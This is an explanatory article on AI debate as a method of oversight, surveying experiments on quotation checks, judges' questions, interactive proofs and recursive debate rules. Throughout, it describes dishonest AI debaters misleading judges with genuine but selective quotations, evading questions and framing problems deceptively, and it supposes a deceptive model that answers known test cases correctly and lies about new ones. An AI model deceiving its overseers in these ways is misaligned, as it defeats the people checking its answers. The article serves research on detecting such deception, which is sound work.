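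Misleading but genuine quotations are common in these experiments, partly by design. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research because its long stories contain many passages that seem to support the most tempting wrong answer. On other datasets, their models often couldn't construct a plausible case for the false answer they were told to defend, and gave up.

### Quotations without arguments

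Khan and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system, to find out how much the quotations contributed. In both debate and consultancy, they tested versions in which the experts could only write arguments, only quote, or do both. GPT-4-Turbo served as the judge and also played the experts, with each contribution selected from sixteen attempts.

The judge was least accurate when it saw only the experts' arguments. Adding quotations to the arguments improved its accuracy, but it was far more accurate when it saw the quotations alone.

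Khan and colleagues argue that prose helps the expert defending the wrong answer more than the one defending the right answer. In prose, a dishonest expert can describe events that never happened or give a false explanation of a real passage. An expert who can only quote is limited to the text of the story, which generally favours the right answer. The researchers had made this especially likely by choosing questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Similarly, debaters in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits could mislead the judge only through their choice of real pixels.

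The researchers nevertheless kept the arguments in their main experiments because they considered the combined format more natural for human judges to read and closer to how people would use debate in practice. In the airlock example, a judge who saw only the two quotations would have to work out alone why they conflict. Longer debates would be harder still, because no one could explain how a passage relates to one twenty pages later.

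The ablation is also weaker evidence about people than about models, since the only judge was GPT-4-Turbo. A person might find a bare list of quotations harder to interpret than a model does, or might be better at resisting misleading prose. However, in a survey that 16 of the human judges completed partway through the project, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding. The ablation also compared quoting with not quoting, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the software's labels.

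Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed quotations labeled unverified, even though their instructions told them not to. The researchers treated this as a form of sycophancy and revised the judge's instructions to reduce it. A stricter system could delete every quotation that failed the check before the judge read it. This would also remove honest quotations with small copying errors, and it wouldn't catch a false quotation that a debater wrote without tags.

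### How well the experts chose their quotations

Michael and colleagues recorded how much new text the experts quoted in each round, out of a combined allowance of 500 characters. Multiplying that amount by the average number of rounds and dividing by the average story length reproduces the reported shares of the story quoted by human experts. The GPT-4 shares in this table come from the same calculation.

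| Format | New characters quoted per round | Quoted text that repeated earlier quotations | Share of the story shown | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 3% | 3.5% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 2% | 5.8% | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 35% | about 1.7% | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 26% | about 2.6% | 80% |

Judges saw the most text in human consultancies and were least accurate there, so the amount of text quoted is a poor guide to the judge's accuracy. Judges in human debates saw a low share of the text, which suggests that a judge may be able to settle a question about a long document after seeing a small part of it. But each of these questions concerned a single short story, and a question about a whole scientific field might need evidence from many sources.

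Honest debaters' failure to choose the right passages was the most common cause of wrong verdicts after debates in both QuALITY experiments. It contributed to about 11 wrong verdicts in the 154 human debates. In the debates between AI systems, the honest debater often didn't use a passage from the story that clearly supported the right answer or disproved something the opponent had said. Some debaters also repeated quotations when they could have added new ones.

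Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were wrong in 12% of debates. About two-thirds of those errors, or about 8% of all debates, involved badly chosen quotations. If better quotations had reversed all of those verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 88% to about 96%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because many wrong verdicts had more than one cause.

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds with model judges. The extra rounds gave debaters more chances to quote but did not improve the judges' accuracy. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell significantly after the second round. The researchers suspected that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on, and that an honest debater who was better at finding the best passages could limit the drop in accuracy.

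These results come from human debaters and from models released in 2023. Newer models handle long texts better and would probably miss fewer passages. But better searching won't help when no passage contains the answer. Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the failed debates, and that 14% required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. For example, a character's jealousy might be apparent only from her behaviour over a whole story. An honest debater can quote several incidents, but the judge still has to accept an interpretation of them.

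### Evidence when there is no text to quote

Many questions people would want to ask an advanced AI system have no single source text. Bowman argues that debaters should still have to support factual claims with some kind of evidence, and that this is why training them to win doesn't simply teach them to make things up. He suggests links to scientific papers, or code the judge can run to check that it does what a debater claims. Michael and colleagues expect debates about computer programs to need an interpreter to run the code. For unsettled scientific questions, they suggest that debaters might eventually propose real experiments for the judge to carry out. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematical debates and experimental data for debates about physics. Debaters could also offer formal proofs, since software can check every step.

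Like a quotation check, each of these would confirm something narrow and leave the judge with a further decision.

| Evidence | What a check can confirm | What the judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a scientific paper | The paper contains these words | Whether the paper is right, and whether other research agrees |
| Running a program | The program gave this output for this input | Whether it would behave the same way with other inputs |
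| Simulation | The model gives this result with these settings | Whether the model and settings match reality |
| Experimental data | The record contains these measurements | Whether they answer the question |
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement means the same as the question |

The first row differs greatly from the QuALITY experiments. A genuine quotation from a short story's narrator is usually enough to establish a fact, because the story is the final authority on what happens in it, whereas a genuine quotation from a scientific paper establishes only that someone wrote it. A dishonest debater could quote the one study that found an effect and ignore twenty that didn't. The opponent could quote some of the others, but the judge would then have to weigh studies of different quality. Khan and colleagues consider it an open question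 how well their results would apply to debates that draw on a much larger body of evidence, such as published research.

Running code can settle some disputes completely. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a program correctly sorts every list of numbers. The debater who says it doesn't needs only one list that comes out in the wrong order, which the judge can confirm by running the program. Test runs can't prove the other debater right, because even after a thousand correct results the next list might fail. If no failing list appears, the judge is again relying on the first debater's ability to find one.

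A formal proof could cover every possible list, but the judge would have to understand exactly what it proves. Someone could prove that a program's output is always in order even if the program deletes all the numbers, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The software would accept the proof, and a judge who knows little about programming might not notice that the formal statement doesn't require the program to keep the numbers. The opponent would have to explain the omission in words the judge could follow.

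A tool also helps only if the judge pays attention to the result. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) tested debates about code, logic and mathematics with much newer models. In the pairings where debate failed to help, the judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of verifying them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to verify. One of these judges was Qwen3-4B, a small model that judged debates on code and mathematics by the much larger Qwen3.5-35B. A calculator or interpreter might prevent the arithmetic mistakes. It would help a judge that only summarises less, unless the debate required a check before the verdict and showed the result prominently. Even then, the judge might ignore the result, as the earlier model judges sometimes ignored the label on an unverified quotation.

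### Knowledge that cannot be cited

A capable model may also have knowledge that it can't support with a document, a program or a proof. During training, it learns patterns from a vast amount of text, and it can use them later without being able to identify their source. Khan and colleagues call this parametric knowledge, because the model stores it in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

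People have knowledge like this too. A fluent English speaker knows that "a big red house" sounds right and "a red big house" sounds wrong, but may not be able to state a rule. The speaker learned this from many thousands of sentences, and quoting any one of them would prove very little. Michael and colleagues write that debaters might be unable to briefly explain or justify expert intuition, linguistic knowledge and practical know-how. Their experiments don't test this, because a small amount of text from a story was usually enough to settle the question.

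Some knowledge could be cited in principle but is hard to find in writing. Bowman describes a chemistry question from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by people with PhD-level training. The question mentions a reaction that produces a bright yellow compound. He guesses that the scientific literature contains evidence of the colour, but that many papers about the compound don't mention it. An experienced chemist might recognise the compound immediately and still need a long time to find a source that would convince an outsider.

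If the judge insists on evidence, debates about such questions may end without a decision. Bowman accepts this and wants judges to stay at 50% confidence when one debater has argued better but hasn't given them a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. Fewer debates would then produce a confident verdict, but those verdicts should be more reliable. People would also be unable to use some of what the AI system knows, which might include the expert judgement they consulted it for.

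People could also test the skill directly. If a model claims to recognise a disease from an X-ray but can't explain how, they could give it X-rays of patients whose diagnosis they already know and count how often it is right. A high score would be good evidence that the model has the ability, but weaker evidence that it is telling the truth about a new patient, because a deceptive model that could tell which cases were tests might answer those correctly and lie about others.

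## Questions from the judge

Debaters choose their evidence without knowing what the judge finds unclear. In the airlock dispute, they might spend a whole round arguing about when the alarm sounded while the judge wonders whether Tomas had any reason to protect Ilse. In static debate, that question is addressed only if a debater happens to raise it, but in interactive debate the judge can ask it, and both debaters then know what they have to settle. A question can also expose evasion, for example when one debater answers with a quotation and the other changes the subject.

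### Two ways of letting the judge speak

In Michael and colleagues' design, the judge takes the first turn and gives a starting probability for each answer. The debaters then write their opening statements without seeing each other's. From then on, the judge and the two debaters take turns. The judge can write as much as a debater can, and may ask a question, explain how they understand the story so far, or demand that one side prove something. On every turn, the judge also updates the two probabilities, which the debaters can see, and then either ends the debate or asks for another round.

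The platform held back each debater's reply until both had finished. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and the delay could have given them away.

Khan and colleagues gave the judge less control. Their debates always lasted three rounds, and the judge could write to the debaters after the first and second. These messages went into the transcript for everyone to read. The judge gave probabilities only at the end. The researchers instructed the AI debaters to answer the judge's questions in the way that best supported their own side, and reminded them that the aim was to win, "not absolute honesty". A question could therefore make a dishonest debater address a topic, but the judge still depended on the opponent to correct a false answer.

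### When another round is worth its cost

A judge who decides when to end a debate needs an incentive to stop. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule provides one with the formula log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gives to the right answer and t is the number of rounds. Each extra round subtracts 0.05 points, so the judge should continue only if another round is likely to raise log₂(p) by more than that.

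Suppose a judge is 70% confident in one answer and is well calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% confidence turn out to be right 70% of the time. Stopping now gives an average score of

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88,

leaving out the cost of earlier rounds, which the judge has already paid. Now suppose the judge has asked whether Tomas had a reason to protect Ilse, and expects the answers to raise this confidence to 90% or lower it to 50%, with equal chances. The two possibilities have to average 70%, because a judge who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. At 90%, the average score is −0.47, and at 50% it is −1. The mean of these is −0.73, and subtracting the cost of the round leaves −0.78. This is better than −0.88, so the judge should continue.

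| Confidence after the next round, with equal chances | Average score from stopping now | Average score from continuing once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50% | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| 82% or 58% | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| 75% or 65% | −0.88 | −0.92 |

When the judge is 70% confident, a round is worth holding if they expect it to move their confidence up or down by more than about 12 percentage points. Once the judge is more than about 99.4% confident, even a round certain to settle the question isn't worth holding.

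Michael and colleagues also measured how much judges gained from each round. The average round improved log₂(p) by 0.09 in debates between people, almost twice the penalty for a round, but by only 0.01 in consultancies with people. The judges' average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, so the average consultancy judge would have done better not to ask anything. The penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that −1.24. Most of the rest of the shortfall came from judges who were confident and wrong, because the logarithmic score penalises them heavily.

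### Stopping too early

In human debates, 25% of wrong verdicts came after a single round, when each debater had made an opening statement without seeing the other's and neither had had a chance to expose a lie. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and immediately ended the debate, so no one could respond to the new reasoning. The figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%.

As a simple remedy, Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round after the first, and one more whenever the judge changes sides. They also suggest increasing the reward for a correct verdict, which would make the penalty for extra rounds relatively smaller.

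The percentages correspond to about six and two of the 24 wrong verdicts. If the remedy had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. This is an upper limit, because some of those judges would have been wrong anyway. The error analysis also doesn't show how many judges stopped after one round and were right, so it's unclear how risky early stopping was.

Overconfidence probably contributed. Judges who were at least 95% confident at the end of a human debate were right only 88% of the time. A judge who is 95% confident would expect further rounds to add at most 0.29 to their average score, but if they are right 88% of the time, the possible gain is about 0.58. Judges can use the scoring rule to decide when to stop only if their probabilities are accurate, and those probabilities were least accurate at the point where most judges would consider stopping.

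Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three partly to avoid this problem. None of the 16 judges who answered their survey said they usually made up their minds after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

### What experiments found

Judges asked no questions in the earliest tests with QuALITY stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, supported by one to three passages from the story. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. Some workers had only the story, some also had the selected passages, and some had the passages and the arguments. Workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the passages but no arguments.

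The two arguments in each pair were independent of each other, and the researchers thought judges might need to see replies. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten writers produced counter-arguments. The 16 judges, the better half of a pool of 32, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain.

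| What judges saw besides the story | Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | Lower | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passages, arguments and counter-arguments | Lower | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Passages only | Higher | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Passages, arguments and counter-arguments | Higher | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either penalty.

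A year later, Michael and colleagues' interactive debates succeeded with stories from the same dataset. The judge's questions probably don't explain the difference, because Khan and colleagues' human judges did well in static debates too. A better explanation is that Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves. They were already right about three-quarters of the time without any arguments, and they could rely on their own reading instead of the debate. Neither of the 2022 experiments was a true hidden-evidence test.

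Michael and colleagues ran no static debates, so their results can't show how much the questions contributed. Khan and colleagues compared static debates with ones where the judge could ask questions, and found that human judges were equally accurate in both. They called this surprising, since questions let judges direct a debate towards what they are most unsure about.

In another experiment, GPT-4-Turbo asked the judge's questions in debates between other copies of the same model on 400 reading-comprehension questions. Several different models then judged the transcripts, and all of them were less accurate than after a static debate.

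Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used newer models on code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. In preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, they found that questions from the judge had no significant effect on accuracy, and they left the questions out of their main experiments. They give no figures for those runs, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that Khan and colleagues' result isn't limited to stories or to the models of 2023.

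Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, with a model questioning the consultant between rounds. The extra rounds made model judges more accurate, whereas extra rounds of debate, in which nobody asked questions, did not. Consultants became less persuasive as the rounds went on, whether they defended the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers suggest that a judge who asks more questions becomes less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant says. But each extra round added both a question and more text from the consultant, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

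It also didn't seem to matter who asked the consultant questions. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between static consultancy, where a person read a transcript of GPT-4-Turbo questioning the consultant, and interactive consultancy, where the person asked the questions.

### Why questions added so little

An opponent may already provide most of what a judge would ask for. In the ship's captain example, the honest debater quotes the radio message without being asked. This would explain why longer questioning seemed to help in consultancy, while adding questions to a debate did not.

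The opponent may help the judge more through its evidence than through its replies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, model judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, even though debaters with only one turn can't answer each other. If opening statements already contain most of the useful evidence, the judge's questions can bring out little more.

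However, in 26% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, the honest debater had not responded adequately to the opponent's arguments. A judge could have noticed this and insisted on a reply. More often, the honest debater chose its quotations badly. It would have been harder for the judge to think of a question then, because a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know that a better passage exists. The judge can always ask "Is there anything else in the story about this?", but a debater who overlooked the passage once may overlook it again.

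Judges may not have been skilled enough at asking questions. Michael and colleagues describe consultancies in which careful questioning drew the evidence out of a dishonest expert, but in most of the failed consultancies it didn't. Accuracy dropped when GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, which suggests that poor questions can do harm, possibly because answers use up space. Khan and colleagues' debaters had 150 words per turn whether or not they had a question to answer, so answering an irrelevant question could leave no room for a useful quotation. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

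Questions also reveal the judge's thinking to the debaters. A dishonest debater who knows that the judge doubts one explanation can drop it and try another. Judges' messages do reveal their views. When Khan and colleagues trained a judge model on transcripts from the earlier human debates, they removed the judge's final message because people often said which answer they were leaning towards. They also found that GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was better calibrated when it judged interactive debates containing human messages, probably because it could read what the person thought.

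There is no evidence yet that seeing the judge's messages helps the dishonest debater. The honest debater reads the same messages and can use them to correct a misunderstanding. Michael and colleagues' judges disclosed exact probabilities every round and still reached 84% accuracy. But those debaters were people who took part in a limited number of debates. A model trained over many thousands of debates would have far more opportunity to learn to exploit a judge's hints. Researchers could test this by hiding the judge's probabilities from the debaters in half the debates and comparing the results.

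The human experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from judges' questions. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts, split about equally among four formats, so static and interactive debate had roughly 240 each. With accuracy near 88%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the two is about ±6 percentage points, and probably wider because the same 21 judges answered the same 47 questions. If questioning the debaters had prevented a third of the errors, raising accuracy from 88% to 92%, this experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

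Of these explanations, the opponent's evidence and the judge's ignorance of the story fit the results best, and both are compatible with questions having a small, undetected benefit. If they are right, questions should help more when the opponent is weak. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debates suggest a limit to this. GPT-4 engaged poorly with its opponent's arguments, which should have given the judges plenty to ask about, but they reported that it was hard to get new quotations from GPT-4 by asking.

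### What questioning a single expert can guarantee

These results are at odds with a well-known theorem about questioning. In complexity theory, an interactive proof is an exchange between a prover, which may have unlimited computing power and may lie, and a verifier, which is limited to polynomial time but can ask randomly chosen questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE this way (IP = PSPACE). In the 2018 debate paper, Irving and colleagues needed two debaters to reach PSPACE because an adviser who simply gives the judge a statement gets only as far as NP, but one untrusted adviser is enough if the judge can ask random questions.

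The verifier's questions must be random. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance and hand it over as a single statement, and the verifier could then decide only problems in NP.

A judge who asks random questions also has to find the lie without an opponent's help. In the earlier example of counting the primes from 1 to 16, Bob always pointed to the half of the range that contained Alice's error. Without him, the judge could pick a half at random each time, but would have to guess right four times in a row to reach the false number. If Alice confines her error to one number, the chance of catching her is 1 in 16. For a range of a billion numbers, it is about 1 in a billion.

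Interactive proofs avoid this by translating the claim into one about polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. Suppose Alice has to state a polynomial of degree 3 and gives a false one. If the judge picks one of a million points at random, the chance that the false polynomial matches the true one there is at most 3 in a million. The judge doesn't know the true polynomial, but can make Alice defend her value at that point in the next round. After enough rounds, the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check directly. Even over 30 rounds, the chance that Alice's lie goes undetected is below 1 in 10,000.

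This works because a lie about a polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so almost any question will expose it. A lie in ordinary language can be wrong in just one place, so a dishonest consultant could answer nearly every question about the ship's voyage truthfully and conceal only the radio message. Random questions would mostly get correct answers, which might lead the judge to trust the consultant. The verifier in an interactive proof also checks each answer by exact calculation. Nobody knows how to translate a question like "Why did the captain turn back?" into polynomials, so a judge has to interpret the answer and may get it wrong.

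One way to still use these proofs is to have a computer program do the checking and ask people only for judgments that the program can't make. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* how Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with a single prover. Chen and colleagues represent a task as a computation that occasionally consults a person, and design the exchange so that the program needs only a few of those judgments to catch a false claim. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the person is mistaken, which is also true of the similar theory of debate.

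Zhang and colleagues make the person the verifier and allow for mistakes. In each round, the person chooses a check and the language model supplies the details needed to carry it out. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim. The person accepts the claim only once the passed checks provide enough evidence to cross a preset threshold, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

A check counts as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answers. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the schedule has to meet 20 requirements about speakers and rooms. If the claim is false, a person who checks one requirement at random against the records has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a conflict. This guarantee is weak, because it would take 59 such checks to reduce the chance of missing a conflict below 5%.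 It would be quicker to check all 20 requirements once.

Some tasks allow much stronger checks. A person can test whether a matrix C is the product of matrices A and B by picking a random column r of zeros and ones and checking whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and it exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. Suppose the model gives an adequate answer 98% of the time and the person carries out a check correctly 95% of the time. A true claim then passes each matrix check at least 93% of the time (0.98 × 0.95). A false one passes at most 55% of the time, allowing 50% for an unlucky choice of column and 5% for human error.

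| Checks that must all pass | Greatest chance of accepting a false claim | Least chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 93% |
| 5 | 5% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 49% |

Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both limits. The limit on false claims holds even if the model adapts its lies to the person's earlier questions. They also work out when several small checks are more reliable than one large one for a person with limited time and attention. That depends on how much easier each small check is, which someone has to measure for each task.

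In their framework, a question that only asks for clarification can help the person choose the next check, but it doesn't count as evidence. Most questions a judge could ask about a story are of this kind. "Did Tomas have a reason to protect Ilse?" may produce a helpful answer, but no one can say how often the question would expose a false answer. A judge who has received ten plausible answers to such questions still has no guarantee like those in the table.

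Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. When the researchers instructed the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the questioner rejected most of its attempts. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

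## Narrowing the dispute to one claim, and who chooses it

A judge's question can steer a debate only if the debaters answer it. In trials at OpenAI in 2019, dishonest debaters often avoided answering, so the researchers wrote rules that narrow a debate, round by round, to one small claim (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020).

### Why free-text debates failed

In these trials, one human expert honestly defended the right answer and another defended a worse one. The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the cube melts. (It stays the same.) Judges could see the problems but found the physics confusing.

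At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked. The researchers had planned to use online workers as judges but worried that the workers would rush, so they switched to stronger judges who could also question the debaters. Even very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer.

One reason was that debaters evaded questions. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges had trouble tracking which questions and objections the debaters had dealt with, and the debaters often just repeated the most persuasive part of their case.

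Dishonest debaters also took control of the framing by dividing up the problem in a misleading way. They then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who focused on attacking this account seemed to do worse than those who presented their own explanation.

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. A format that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% would miss this target, even if the improvement were statistically significant. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and the high target also let them reject bad formats quickly.

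### The structured rules

The rules that the team found most promising work like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, giving two to four subclaims in support of their position. The position and its subclaims together can take up 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They can object to one subclaim or to the way the subclaims fit together.
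3. Each debater either concedes or challenges each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection, together with the claim it attacks, becomes the subject of the next round. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection.
5. This continues until the debate reaches a depth limit or no challenged objections remain. The judge then decides the final round, and its winner wins the whole debate.

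When the debaters write at the same time, it is harder for either to impose a framework, because each must present a case and can attack the other's.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the melting ice cube lowers the water level, because the bubble makes the cube push aside extra water until the air escapes. The honest debater objects that the bubble weighs almost nothing, so it doesn't make the cube push aside more water. If the dishonest debater concedes this, their argument fails. If they challenge it, the next round is only about whether the bubble makes the cube push aside more water. The dishonest debater might argue that anything that takes up space must push water aside. The honest debater can reply that a floating object pushes aside only its own weight of water, which is why a beach ball hardly sinks into a pool. A judge who couldn't answer the original question may well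 be able to decide this narrower one.

Irving and colleagues had already proposed that exposing one flaw should be enough to win. In competitive debating, debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that judges might find their rule unnatural. If a debater makes one moving point and one weaker point, the judge may still believe the moving one after the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading.

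It is also unclear what a judge should conclude when a debate ends early because the debaters have conceded every objection. The team told judges to assume that each conceded objection would probably have held up, but was fairly sure this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from raising any objection with a better chance of succeeding than that, so some objections will be poor. The opponent may still concede a poor objection if conceding it is less damaging than risking the whole debate on it.

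Barnes and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for the structured debates, and wrote that their debate formats still had many easy-to-find failures. Several larger experiments since then, including Michael and colleagues', have used free text. Carro and colleagues also used it, giving their AI debaters three rounds of argument and forbidding them to concede. Because Michael and colleagues' debates used free text, the 84% accuracy their human judges reached is not evidence for or against recursion. Free text may also work better for stories than for physics problems, because debaters can use genuine quotations from a story to counter evasion, and physics problems offer nothing comparable to quote.

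### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge who catches a debater lying can then rule against that debater immediately, and can accept any claim both debaters agree on. The team thought this would be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

The assumption will sometimes be false, but they argue that this doesn't affect optimal play. If the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, whatever the judge does when both debaters lie.

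During training, however, both debaters will probably say false things. If they agree on a false claim, the judge will accept it. A judge who catches one debater lying will trust the other, who may also be lying. Training works by rewarding small improvements, but Barnes and colleagues also worried that a judge who favours complete honesty may not reliably reward a debater for lying less. A debater that cut its false claims from ten per debate to five might lose just as often as before, in which case training would not push it to improve further.

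A reader commenting on Barnes and colleagues' write-up suggested that this problem might partly solve itself, because the debater who lies more blatantly will tend to be caught first. If one debater lies three times as often as the other, and the judge is equally likely to notice any lie, the more frequent liar will be caught first about three times out of four. This would push training towards honesty, but only if judges treat every lie as decisive. The reader also pointed out that a debater who is about to be caught will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

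### Who picks the branch

Barnes and colleagues' rules don't specify which challenged objection the debate should continue on. In Irving and colleagues' game, the challenging debater chooses, as Bob did when he pointed to the half of the range where Alice had miscounted the primes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the challenger a similar role in a review of scientific studies. One model explains why it includes or excludes each study, and the other can stop it at a decision it thinks is wrong. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debater who made the argument picks the subclaim after the opponent estimates how likely each one is to be true. The judge could also choose, or the choice could be random.

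Suppose an argument rests on 1,024 small claims and its conclusion holds only if all of them are true. Each round splits the remaining claims into two halves and continues with one of them, so after ten rounds the judge has a single claim to check. If all the claims are true, the argument survives no matter who chooses the halves. If one claim is false, the debate exposes it only if all ten choices keep the half that contains it.

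This table assumes that the judge always decides the final claim correctly. The last column also assumes that half of all arguments are entirely true and the other half contain one false claim.

| Who picks the half | Chance of reaching the false claim | Share of surviving arguments that are true |
|---|---|---|
| A challenger who knows where the flaw is | 100% | 100% |
| A judge who picks the right half 99% of the time | 90% | 91% |
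| A judge who picks the right half 90% of the time | 35% | 61% |
| Chance | 0.1% (1 in 1,024) | 50% |
| The dishonest debater, free to pick either half | 0% | 50% |

The first row depends on what the challenger knows. A challenger who picks the right half only 99% of the time does no better than a judge with the same accuracy. Some arguments are also too large for either debater to find the flaw.

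Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose the branch, as in the last row, but only from among challenged objections. They gave the dishonest debater this choice to be conservative, since an honest debater who can win on the branch their opponent picks should be able to win on any other. Because the choice is limited to challenged objections, the dishonest debater can't continue on a true half of their own argument that nobody disputes. They can object to something true in the honest debater's argument and continue on that, but then they have to defend a false objection. As long as the honest debater objects only to false claims and challenges every false objection, they will be on the right side of whichever dispute comes next. The opponent can still choose the dispute that will confuse the judge most.

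### What the choice would ask of a judge

The judge knows which part of an argument is hardest to believe, but choosing the branch would require them to find the flaw in an argument they need help to assess. The debaters could each recommend a branch, but they would recommend different ones, and the judge would have to decide whom to believe ten times before reaching the claim meant to settle the dispute.

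The errors also accumulate. A judge would have to pick the right half about 99% of the time to reach the false claim in 90% of debates. People who judged complete debates about QuALITY stories reached two accuracies, the higher of which was 88%. A judge who picked the right half 88% of the time would reach the false claim in only 28% of debates. The comparison is rough, because picking a half could be easier or harder than giving a verdict.

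A single wrong choice leaves the debate in a half without the flaw, where every claim is true. The honest debater then has nothing to attack, and the dishonest debater can win by telling the truth. The judge could go back and try the other half, but only after suspecting a mistake, and going back often would use up the time that recursion saves.

Irving and colleagues discuss amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. The AI system then trains on the results, and further models can learn to do the person's part. Amplification is related to letting judges choose branches in a debate, which Irving and colleagues don't propose. They see an advantage for debate over amplification because debate could work even when people can't find the right subquestions. For example, suppose someone wants the best of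 1,000 holiday destinations and can compare only two at a time. In a debate, one debater names a destination, the other names a better one if there is one, and the person makes a single comparison. Amplification would need about ten levels of subquestions to narrow 1,000 down to one. Irving and colleagues add that the advantage disappears if developers train the system that asks the subquestions to expose errors in the answers, because it then acts much like a debater who challenges the other's answer.

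No controlled study appears to have compared debates in which the judge picks the branch with debates in which a debater does. The closest evidence is from the experiments that let judges direct a debate by asking questions, which found no clear benefit. But a question doesn't commit the debaters to one branch, so letting the judge choose the branch could work better or worse. Researchers could test this by planting one error in each of several long arguments, varying only who chooses the branch, and comparing how often the two kinds of debate reach the error.

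### When a random choice is enough

Choosing a claim at random did badly in the table because the conclusion depended on every one of the 1,024 claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that random choice can work well when the conclusion could still hold with a few claims wrong.

Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even without knowing which papers she is wrong about, Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error if he picks one of the 66 at random. After 11 picks, the chance that he has missed every error is below 5%.

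Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single error would overturn the conclusion, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he is right, Alice loses without anyone checking a paper.

The paper measures this sensitivity with a number, ρ, calculated from the rule that combines the subclaims and from the answers Alice gives. If Bob chooses with the right probabilities, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. For Alice's two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For a conclusion that needs all of its n subclaims, ρ is n. Over d rounds, the chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check is at least

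ρ⁻ᵈ.

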